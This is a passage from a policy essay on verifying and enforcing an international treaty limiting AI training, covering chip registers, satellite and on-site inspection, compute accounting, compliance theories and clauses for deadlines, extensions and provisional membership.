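Monitoring can start with declarations, such as the chip register in the MIRI draft. A dishonest owner can leave chips out, but outsiders can compare the declared total with sales. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. A chip's ownership also doesn't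 show which building it is in.

Satellites can find large data centres without the host's permission, mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers or chillers, which are unusual for a building of about 2,000 square metres. At 1,000 chips, the equipment looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket. A 100-chip site fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. This was a single study with a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better.

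Electricity records have a similar weakness, because paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily day and night, as data centres do. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that a government could also hide a site on purpose by building underground, pumping the waste heat into a large body of water, or putting the chips inside a power plant. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a government does so, nobody can rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They are therefore less optimistic than Scher and colleagues about sites of that size.

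On-site counts are more exact. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart describe how inspectors could count the chips at declared sites, check a random sample against the register, and leave cameras behind to make sure nobody removes any. A sample can be quite small. If 500 of 10,000 declared chips were missing, the chance of 60 random checks failing to reveal it would be

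0.95^60 ≈ 5%

If only 50 chips were missing, inspectors would need about 600 checks for the same confidence. A count gives no information about chips at other sites or how the counted chips are used after the inspectors leave.

Finding out what chips are computing is harder, unless they are switched off, which a camera can confirm. For chips that stay on, engineers can use the slow connections mentioned in the previous section between groups of, say, 128 chips, and allow fast connections only within each group. Better methods of training across distant sites could make this limit ineffective.

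Software can also recognise AI training from power use and network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports 95% accuracy when the cloud company cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested the method against an owner who disguises the work.

A stricter method is to make the owner log every job and save copies of the model along the way. Inspectors then repeat small pieces of the work, in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, and see whether the results match. They also add up the chip time they could not verify:

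unexplained FLOP = chips × FLOP per chip per day × days × unverified share of chip time

In the previous section, 10,000 chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in 120 days. If inspectors verified 95% of that time, the chips could still perform 5 × 10^24 FLOP in the remaining 5%, five times the MIRI limit. Inspectors would have to verify 99% to bring the remainder down to the limit. So large sites are the easiest to find, but inspectors must account for their chip time most exactly.

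Finally, chips could record their own use. Manufacturers could build a secure meter into each new chip, or engineers could fit existing chips with a separate secure processor, inside an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but its counters are for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a hostile owner. Even perfect meters would miss any chip without one, including old chips in a hidden warehouse. Governments would also worry that a rival had built a secret weakness into the design.

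The best way to find a small hidden site may be a tip from someone who works there. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence could give some assurance with little preparation. The amount of assurance depends on how many people know about the site and how loyal they are, but a site with 100 chips needs very few people.

### When each step could be ready

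The times in the table run from the day governments begin serious work, and the dates are based on an assumed start in January 2027. Most estimates come from Scher and Thiergart, but those for the first weeks and for refitting existing chips come from Scher and colleagues, and those for new chips come from Ansari.

| Time needed | Date | What inspectors could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | January 2027 | Whether a declared chip is switched off; the largest data centres, which intelligence agencies probably know already |
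| Days or weeks | Early 2027 | The location of other large data centres, and the number of chips in them |
| Up to 1 year | By January 2028 | All declared chips, against a register; reports from insiders |
| 1-2 years | 2028 | Whether slow connections separate groups of chips |
| 1-3 years | 2028-2029 | Power use and network traffic, with special sensors |
| 1-6 years | 2028-2032 | Samples of declared work, repeated in a trusted data centre |
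| 3-7 years | 2030-2033 | The use of existing chips, through secure devices fitted to them |
| 5.5-8 years | Mid-2032 to 2034 | The use of new chips, through built-in meters in wide use |

These figures are rough. Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of theirs and assume political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Ansari's estimates for secure chips and those of Scher and colleagues both come from a 2024 report by Onni Aarne and others, so they are not independent of each other.

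The later steps are still not much closer. In 2025 Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on secure chips since Aarne's report, so they still expected development to take two to five years. In April 2026 Ansari still classed on-chip metering as needing research and development.

Two papers from 2026 may help with the earlier steps. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a way to record the data entering and leaving a cluster without a processor that both sides trust. The record would give inspectors raw evidence of what the chips were used for, but they would need other methods to establish whether the use was legal. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests testing verification on exported chips before any treaty exists. One idea is to ask buyers at short notice to return randomly chosen chips, which a buyer who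 had smuggled them elsewhere could not do.

Only the first two rows and part of the third fit within the MIRI draft's 120 days. For years after that, a member would have to let foreign inspectors work inside its data centres or keep many of its chips switched off. Scher and Thiergart stress that access can often take the place of technology that doesn't exist yet. A government that refuses such access is in effect asking the others to wait until the 2030s for that technology.

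Baker and colleagues also limit their analysis to work that uses thousands of chips for several months. A 12-day run on 1,000 chips falls outside that scope, so even their full set of methods might not detect it.

### The case for an incomplete system

In his 2023 study of nuclear verification, Baker recommends that states start with a limited system, as long as its legal powers make the gaps easy to close later. Nuclear inspections grew this way. The IAEA's earliest safeguards covered only research and experimental reactors. During the 1960s they expanded to all of a state's declared nuclear facilities, and in the 1990s inspectors in many countries also began searching for undeclared ones. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites and spies at first, then accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles and later for long-range ones.

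Early inspections made later ones easier to accept, because governments learned that inspectors could work near secret equipment without stealing the secrets. According to an IAEA history that Baker quotes, states would at first have regarded short-notice inspections as "inadmissible infractions of national sovereignty". Such inspections are now a normal part of the IAEA's work.

The IAEA's legal powers mattered as much as its experience. After the 1991 Gulf War revealed that Iraq had come close to building a nuclear weapon, the IAEA found that its existing agreements allowed it to take environmental samples and demand design information earlier, and it soon began to do both. Wider access to undeclared sites required a new agreement, the Additional Protocol. Each state had to ratify it, which took years longer, and some still haven't accepted it. An AI treaty should therefore give its agency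 broad powers from the start, such as the right to visit any building and to adopt new sensors by majority vote, even if the agency has only a few dozen inspectors to use them.

Baker's history shows that all the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones, but not that weak systems usually become strong. The voluntary measures under the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, never led to inspections.

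### The danger of false assurance

Iraq is also the best example for the other side, because it ran part of its secret programme in buildings next to the declared facilities that inspectors were visiting. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret nuclear facilities under the same standard type of agreement. One explanation Baker gives is that the negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find and report such sites. The MIRI draft also relies partly on these agencies.

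A clean inspection of declared sites should barely change anyone's mind about hidden ones. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival has a secret project. If the project exists, inspectors at the declared sites have a 95% chance of finding nothing. If it doesn't, they certainly find nothing. After a clean report, the probability of a secret project is

(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 19%

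If the inspectors could also go elsewhere and had an even chance of finding the project, a clean report would lower the probability that it exists to 11%. Partial monitoring becomes dangerous when officials hear "no violations found" and treat a 19% probability as zero.

Anyone planning to cheat can also use a published schedule to see which sites inspectors will reach last. Defenders of partial monitoring can reply that cheats already know which sites satellites can see, and that splitting a project among small sites makes it slower and more expensive.

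They can also point out that no state has acquired nuclear weapons while a party to the NPT. Other states discovered the secret programmes in time, or the governments running them abandoned them. But those programmes were slow enough for other states to recover from a failed inspection, and a training run might be too fast for that.

### Large sites first, small clusters later

Suppose a state has 500,000 H100-equivalents, with 450,000 at its ten largest sites and 50,000 in small clusters. It declares the ten sites in the first month and the small clusters in the fourth.

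After the first month, inspectors are watching 90% of the chips. Officials could still secretly gather 5,000 of the others, 1% of the national total, in a warehouse too small for satellites to identify. At the speed assumed in the previous section, these chips would pass 10^24 FLOP in just over two days and could perform nearly 4 × 10^25 in the 90 days between the declarations. The officials could then return the chips to their owners and declare all of them in the fourth month. The declaration would be accurate and agree with the sales records, so a count would not reveal the run. Inspectors would need old electricity bills, computer logs or a witness to detect it.

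The first declaration still helped. With all 500,000 chips, the state could have performed about 4 × 10^27 FLOP in those 90 days, so monitoring the ten sites reduced the largest possible secret run by at least 90%. By the fourth month the agency would also have trained inspectors and working procedures. Baker's argument is a good account of how the agency would improve, but in this example the improvement comes too late to prevent the run.

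The treaty could close most of the gap without waiting for better technology. Owners of small clusters could report them to their government on the first day, as Scher and colleagues propose, and then keep the chips switched off until inspectors had visited. Running a cluster before its inspection would be a violation, so an inspector who found one running in the second month would not have to work out what it was computing. The agency would need the right to enter any building from the beginning, even though its routine visits followed a schedule. The drawback is that universities and small companies would lose the use of their chips for a few months.

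The large sites also need some protection before they are declared, or the state could move chips out during the first month. To prevent this, Scher and colleagues would send domestic officials and international inspectors to the major data centres on the first day.

### Whether limits should wait for monitoring

Governments have good reasons to want monitoring first. Baker and colleagues think states may refuse to restrain themselves unless they can check on one another. Untested equipment could also damage trust. According to Ansari, no published study measures how often power monitoring misidentifies other work as AI training. If each site's sensor gave a false alarm on 1% of days, an agency watching 100 sites would have to investigate about one false alarm a day.

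But if the limits are delayed until secure chips are available, they will not begin until the 2030s, and better algorithms will make hidden projects smaller in the meantime. At the rate of algorithmic progress Scher and colleagues assume, within two years a project that satellites can usually find today would fit into a site that looks like a supermarket. Ansari adds that chip production may become less concentrated, which would make new chips harder to track.

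Tracking new chips from the factory is therefore the most urgent step, and it can begin before states agree on training limits. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if no new chips can escape tracking, inspectors have to search only for those already hidden when the agreement begins. A state that joins later brings its own hidden stock, so the agency would need a fresh search for each new member.

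On balance, limits should take effect before better monitoring technology is ready, with inspectors inside the large sites and any chips they can't check switched off. As that technology improved, owners could switch more chips back on, which would give them a reason to help develop it. This order makes sense only if governments will accept foreign inspectors and idle chips, and if the agency has a reasonable chance of finding hidden clusters.

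A pilot inspection between the United States and China could test much of this. Each country would open a data centre with a few thousand chips to the other's inspectors for several weeks. On days known only to the host, its engineers would try to hide a small training run among permitted work. The two governments would record how many runs the inspectors caught, how many false alarms they raised, and whether any company secrets leaked. The hosts would have to try hard to hide the runs, because inspectors who can catch a cooperative owner might still miss a hostile one.

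A separate exercise should test the search for hidden sites. One team would conceal clusters of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 chips, and another would have 120 days to find them using satellites, sales records and interviews. If the searchers found most of the 1,000-chip clusters, governments could bring the limits into force and improve the monitoring later. If they found only the 10,000-chip clusters, a limit on training could still stop the big declared projects, but members would need research restrictions or tighter control of chips before they could rely on the limit to stop secret projects. If inspectors also failed to catch disguised training in the data centres they were allowed to enter, governments would have to either switch those chips off or postpone the limits until better checks existed.

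## Why deadlines slip and which clauses hold them

Some members of an AI agency will ask for more time, however good its monitoring is. Suppose that on day 90 of 120 the government in the running example reports that it has stopped the training run but can't find the last of its chips, and asks for two more months. The other members have to decide whether the government is having real difficulty or delaying on purpose. Scholars of international law and politics have argued about that choice since the 1990s.

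### Two explanations of a missed deadline

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that governments generally intend to keep their treaties. They admit that no statistics can prove this, but they think it plausible because governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and officials follow existing rules by default when they have little time to reassess whether each is worth following. They therefore attribute most breaches to unclear rules, a lack of capacity, or the time that large changes take, rather than to bad faith.

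The treaty limiting missile defences had an unclear rule that certain radars must stand on the edge of the country's territory. The Soviet Union built some up to 400 kilometres from the border, which was arguably legal. The United States didn't react, and some observers think this encouraged the Soviet decision to build another about 700 kilometres inland. More detail helps only up to a point, because a precise list encourages people to look for what it omits.

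Capacity matters most when a treaty aims to change what private companies do. Any government can refrain from testing a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere, but cutting pollution takes laws, inspectors and money. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half its members had fully reported their use of CFCs. Most of the others were developing countries that could not report it fully without technical help. Running a chip register takes similar capacity, whereas ordering one company to stop one training run is closer to cancelling a nuclear test.

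Chayes and Chayes judge a treaty by whether overall compliance is acceptable, given what the treaty protects. They compare this to American highways, where police tolerate driving about ten miles an hour over the speed limit. That tolerance would suit a chip register with a few late entries, but not a limit on training, where a single breach could be a disaster.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states usually comply but deny that this makes enforcement unimportant. They imagine a school board member who counts the mistakes at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals. She hears few mistakes in either and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestra that rehearses less may have chosen easier music. Governments likewise choose treaties they can keep. To interpret a good compliance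 record, we need to know the treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. SALT II, for example, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50-70%.

They illustrate the problem with two countries that each charge tariffs of 100%. A bigger cut benefits both, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit. If one country cheats, the other stops cooperating for a time. In their example, the threat of two periods without cooperation is enough to support a tariff cut of 5%. Even the threat of ending cooperation forever supports a cut of only about 37%. In simplified form, the threat works if

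g ≤ b × (δ + δ² + ... + δⁿ)

where g is the one-off gain from cheating, b is the benefit lost in each of n periods of punishment, and δ is the weight a government gives to the next period compared with this one. Downs and colleagues set δ at 0.95, so a permanent punishment adds up to 19b. A government that expected a secret training run to be worth more than 19 periods of cooperation would cheat even if it was certain to lose the treaty. If the run succeeded, its rivals might also be too weak to punish it. Penalties after the event are therefore a poor way to protect a training limit, and members need to be able to stop the run before it finishes.

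The evidence on why states fail to comply is mixed. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States converted two ships into aircraft carriers about 3,000 tons above the 33,000-ton maximum, and a Japanese and an Italian cruiser each exceeded its announced size by 20%. Neither unclear wording nor a lack of capacity explains these overruns. Trade rules also gained stronger penalties as they became more demanding. Under the GATT, either side in a dispute could block a ruling, whereas a WTO ruling takes effect unless every member rejects it.

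START I is harder for Downs and colleagues to explain, because it cut missiles deeply and had no formal penalties, yet both sides met every deadline. They reply that the Soviet system that would have kept building missiles had disappeared, so the treaty may have changed less than it seems. This is plausible, but it makes their theory hard to test, since a critic can always suggest that a successful treaty required little.

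### Whether a late state can't comply or won't

If Chayes and Chayes are right, a government that asks for two more months probably needs them, and the agency should clarify the rules, send technicians and wait. If Downs and colleagues are right, governments will ask for more time more often as idle chips become more valuable. Help alone won't shorten the delay, because a government won't finish until being late is worse for it than being on time.

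The members can respond to a missed deadline without first agreeing on why it happened. They could offer to pay for the search for chips and send staff, on condition that every chip found stays off until an inspector has seen it. This would help a government that is short of staff, while one that wants to keep computing would probably ask for different terms. Accepting the offer doesn't prove good faith, because a state with a secret site could accept and keep that site out of the search.

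The two theories also suit different duties. A company that continues a forbidden run after the first day is doing so deliberately, so the treaty should allow no extension for stopping such runs. But a government that has missed a 20-chip cluster in a university basement may well have tried to find it.

### Starting with a small group

Members can also avoid missed deadlines by choosing carefully which states to admit and when. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) offers a rational-choice explanation for why many international organisations start small and grow. A group that begins with the states keenest to cooperate, and admits others as they become more willing, tends to end up with stricter rules than one that begins with every state.

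The model places states along a line according to the policy each prefers. Members vote on one policy for all, and changing it takes a two-thirds majority. The following example, which is not from the paper, shows why the order of entry can matter. Nine states prefer training limits of 1 × 10^24 FLOP, 2 × 10^24 FLOP and so on up to 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and they change the limit in small steps.

If all nine join at the start, when there is no limit, six of them must agree to each tightening. They stop at 6 × 10^24, because only five want a lower limit. If instead the three strictest states begin alone, they settle on 2 × 10^24 and then admit the others one at a time, strictest first. Each newcomer would like a looser limit, but loosening it also takes a two-thirds vote, so the limit has risen only to 4 × 10^24 by the time all nine are in. The members and the voting rule are the same in both cases,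 but the results differ because the two-thirds requirement makes an existing limit hard to change, whether it is strict or loose.

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, objects that the trade-off between broad membership and deep commitments depends on every member having the same policy. If each state can have its own policy level, admitting a reluctant state doesn't loosen the rules for the others. The Montreal Protocol let members' use of CFCs differ, and it began with countries responsible for 82% of world consumption. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the GATT and WTO, adds that cooperation may become harder as new members join, even in an organisation that avoids the trade-off at its founding.

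An AI treaty's limit on training has to be the same everywhere, because a dangerous model is equally dangerous wherever a company trains it, but the date for completing a chip register can vary. Phased entry could therefore bring in more states without weakening the limit, as long as only such dates differ.

The model's other assumptions fit AI badly. The states that most want a strict limit may have few chips, and the United States and China, which have to be founders, would not accept being outvoted. Gilligan points out that a state can refuse to sign a treaty, whereas a district that loses a vote in a national parliament has to obey the law. Under gradual admission, reluctant states also need time to change their minds, and companies outside the group would continue training in the meantime. The model is more useful for deciding how to admit countries after the two founders, and it supports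 requiring a large majority to relax the training limit later.

### What happened to the EU's transition periods

The European Union has the best data on whether exemptions for new members end. A country joining the EU must accept all existing EU law, so the two sides negotiate mainly over which rules will apply later. According to the Jacques Delors Institute's *The accession treaty to the European Union* (2026), the treaty itself usually has three to six articles, and the annexes are by far the longest part.

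Schimmelfennig and Winzen (2017), in *Eastern enlargement and differentiated integration*, followed the eastern European countries that joined the EU in 2004 and 2007. One of their datasets records which articles of the EU's main treaties bind each country in each year. They counted opt-outs as one "differentiation" if they were in the same policy area and started and ended together. Staying out of the Schengen area of passport-free travel therefore counts once, although it involves more than 150 articles. They also separated exemptions, which free a country from a duty, from discrimination, which denies it a benefit.

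Seven of the eight Central and Eastern European countries that joined the EU in 2004 started with six departures from its uniform rules, and Slovenia started with five. Only two of the six were exemptions, covering state aid to industry and purchases of land by foreigners. The other four kept the new members out of the euro and Schengen and restricted their workers and service companies. By 2013 only some restrictions on capital, such as those on land purchases, and the exclusion of several countries from the euro remained for this group. Bulgaria and Romania, which joined in 2007, were further behind.

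Schimmelfennig and Winzen compared the eastern newcomers' exemptions from ordinary EU laws with those of Greece, Portugal and Spain. By about 2012 the two groups had similar numbers of exemptions, mainly because the southern countries' total had declined while the eastern countries' total stayed roughly level. Once the eastern countries could vote, they gained a very small number of exemptions in fields such as health and the environment.

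The euro is the most useful exception. New EU members must adopt it eventually, but no treaty sets a date. The Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland were not allowed to adopt it at first and later became reluctant to, and all three still have their own currencies 22 years after joining the EU. This fits the idea that a transition needs an end date but doesn't prove it, because governments also care much more about their currency than about most market rules.

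The study has other limits. It records whether a law binds a country, not whether the country obeys it, so an exemption can legally expire without any change in what the country does. It gives equal weight to the euro and a restriction on land purchases. The EU also had unusual power over these countries, which needed its market far more than it needed theirs. An AI agency might have similar power over a small state that depends on imported chips, but not over the United States or China.

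The reason for an exemption seems to affect how long it lasts. Schimmelfennig and Winzen (2014), in *Instrumental and Constitutional Differentiation in the European Union*, distinguish exemptions that come from enlargement, where the concerns are mostly practical, from those that come from treaty revision. Enlargement exemptions expire faster on average. Voluntary opt-outs can also strengthen the opposition that produced them. Malang and Schraff (2023) studied voluntary opt-outs in EU treaties between 1994 and 2018 and found that political parties became more Eurosceptic on average after one. It is therefore safer to grant a transition period to a government that needs six months to find its chips than to one that objects to inspections in principle.

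### A freeze and milestones

A freeze, like the standstill for observers, stops a state from using the transition to get ahead. From the first day, the company may not train above the limit, resume its halted run or start up an unregistered cluster. The government whose company was closest to finishing a model would object most strongly. A government that was behind might also object, because a freeze would keep it behind.

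The obvious way to defeat a freeze is to buy chips or speed up a training run before it starts, while the application is pending. Drafters can prevent this by dating the freeze from the application and keeping any chips the country receives after that date sealed until it becomes a full member. Unclear wording is another risk, as Chayes and Chayes would expect. A company could describe forbidden training as maintenance of an existing model unless the text defined both.

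Interim milestones reveal a delay while there is still time to act. Inspectors should be able to verify each one, such as the registration of every site with more than 1,000 chips. Federal states might object because regional authorities control some of the records, and countries with many small owners would have more work. Milestones fail if nothing happens when a state misses one. The treaty could say that a missed milestone automatically brings in an outside search team, without another vote.

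### Extensions that are hard to get

To extend a deadline, a government would apply at least 30 days before the deadline, name the sites concerned and explain what had gone wrong. The application would fail unless two thirds of the other members approved it. If extensions instead took effect unless members objected, a busy council would allow them by doing nothing.

The treaty should also list acceptable reasons for an extension. These could include a flood, a war or a cluster that is hard to move safely, but not a company's unwillingness to hand over its records. The United States and China would probably demand a veto over each other's extensions, which would let either refuse an honest request out of rivalry. In a large organisation, members are more likely to approve unjustified requests because they expect to need the same favour.

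The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention found a way around its bar on second extensions, because enforcing it would have meant punishing two great powers. A bar is more credible if members are willing to accept the consequences of enforcing it. In an AI treaty, chips that a state hadn't brought into compliance after one extension could stay switched off until it had. The delay would hurt the state responsible for it, and nobody would need to declare a crisis.

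Poor countries and countries at war would object that they might lose the use of their chips through no fault of their own. The agency could make an exception for a hospital's computers by sending an inspector sooner. The clause has no effect on chips that nobody has found.

### Votes, benefits and a status that lapses

The agency can give a provisional member a reason to finish meeting its obligations by withholding voting rights, chips and market access, as it would from an observer. Four of the six differentiations in the EU's 2004 enlargement kept new members from a benefit, despite the EU's reputation for generous transition periods. In The Loop's *'Differentiated membership' would overcome the EU’s enlargement dilemma*, Schimmelfennig proposes extending this method by admitting committed candidates early but excluding them from some policies and benefits until their institutions meet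 the conditions.

Any government that considers itself a great power would resent having no vote. A state loses its incentive to comply if it stops wanting the benefit, as happened with the euro, or can get it elsewhere. A country that makes its own AI chips would not rush to comply for the right to import them, and chip sellers in member states would press their governments for exceptions.

A state can get comfortable with provisional status unless that status lapses on a set date. On that date, the state would lose its seat and benefits without a vote to expel it. Governments with slow parliaments would object, and members might renew the status every year to avoid embarrassing a friendly country. Worse, if the duties lapsed too, a state that had missed every deadline would be free to restart its training run just when the others had most reason to worry. The treaty should end the state's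 rights when provisional status lapses but keep the freeze and the inspections in force for another year.

### Paying for compliance

Aid addresses the delays that Chayes and Chayes describe. They call the Montreal Protocol the first treaty whose members promised significant money towards developing countries' extra costs of complying. An AI agency could pay for staff, storage and rewards for chip owners who come forward. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues use, buying 2,000 chips from small owners would cost roughly $62 million, which is little compared with the price of a large data centre.

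Donors would ask why they should pay a state to obey a treaty, and some recipients would suspect foreign technicians of spying. Aid can also reward delay if it is paid monthly until the work is done. Paying for each chip registered and inspected avoids this. It is better than paying per cluster, because a dishonest owner might split one cluster into several to collect more money. Aid will not persuade a government that wants to hide its chips.

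### An illustrative timetable for the state in the example

Suppose the treaty is already in force and the state applies in February 2028. Sales records suggest it has 40,000 H100-equivalents, of which 20,000 are missing from the register. The dates and numbers are invented to show how the clauses fit together.

| Date in 2028 | What must happen | If it does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 February | The government applies; the company pauses its run; newly bought chips stay sealed | The members do not admit the state |
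| 1 March (day 1) | Provisional membership begins without a vote; the training ban binds; unregistered clusters are off | The state is in breach, with no extension available |
| 10 March (day 10) | All sites above 1,000 chips are on the register; the half-trained model is in a store that the government and agency can open only together | Inspectors switch off the company's large clusters |
| 29 April (day 60) | All clusters above 100 chips are on the register | An outside search team arrives |
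| 29 May (day 90) | Any request for an extension is in, with reasons | Later requests fail |
| 28 June (day 120) | All covered clusters are on the register, and full membership follows once inspectors agree | Two thirds of the members may grant 60 more days for named problems |
| 27 August (day 180) | The only possible extension ends | Chips that inspectors have not checked stay off |
| 30 September | Inspectors finish their checks, and the state becomes a full member | Provisional status lapses; the ban and inspections continue for a year |

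The pause has to begin on 1 February because the training run is already two months old. If the company continued until 1 March, the run would be about 50% larger.

Suppose the government finds 12,000 of the missing chips at two commercial data centres by 10 March and 6,000 in medium-sized clusters by 29 April. The last 2,000 are in universities and small companies. On 29 May the government is still looking for 500 of these chips and asks for the extension. At the speed assumed earlier, those 500 could perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 60 days if someone had gathered them in one place. That is more than twice the limit in the MIRI draft, but less than 3% of a 10^26 FLOP run.

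The members should probably grant the request if the government has met its earlier dates, accepts the search team and offers a reward to owners. They would knowingly take a small risk, but refusing wouldn't help find the 500 chips. They should refuse the same request if the government missed the April date and is keeping the search team out.

The timetable would need changes for the United States and China, which can't be provisional members of an agency they are founding. They could instead agree to switch their chips back on in equal amounts as inspectors cleared each side. Delay would then deprive both countries of computing power. But the country that was behind might not mind, because its delay would also keep its rival's chips off. The agreement would therefore need a date after which the side that had complied could switch its chips back on without waiting for the other.
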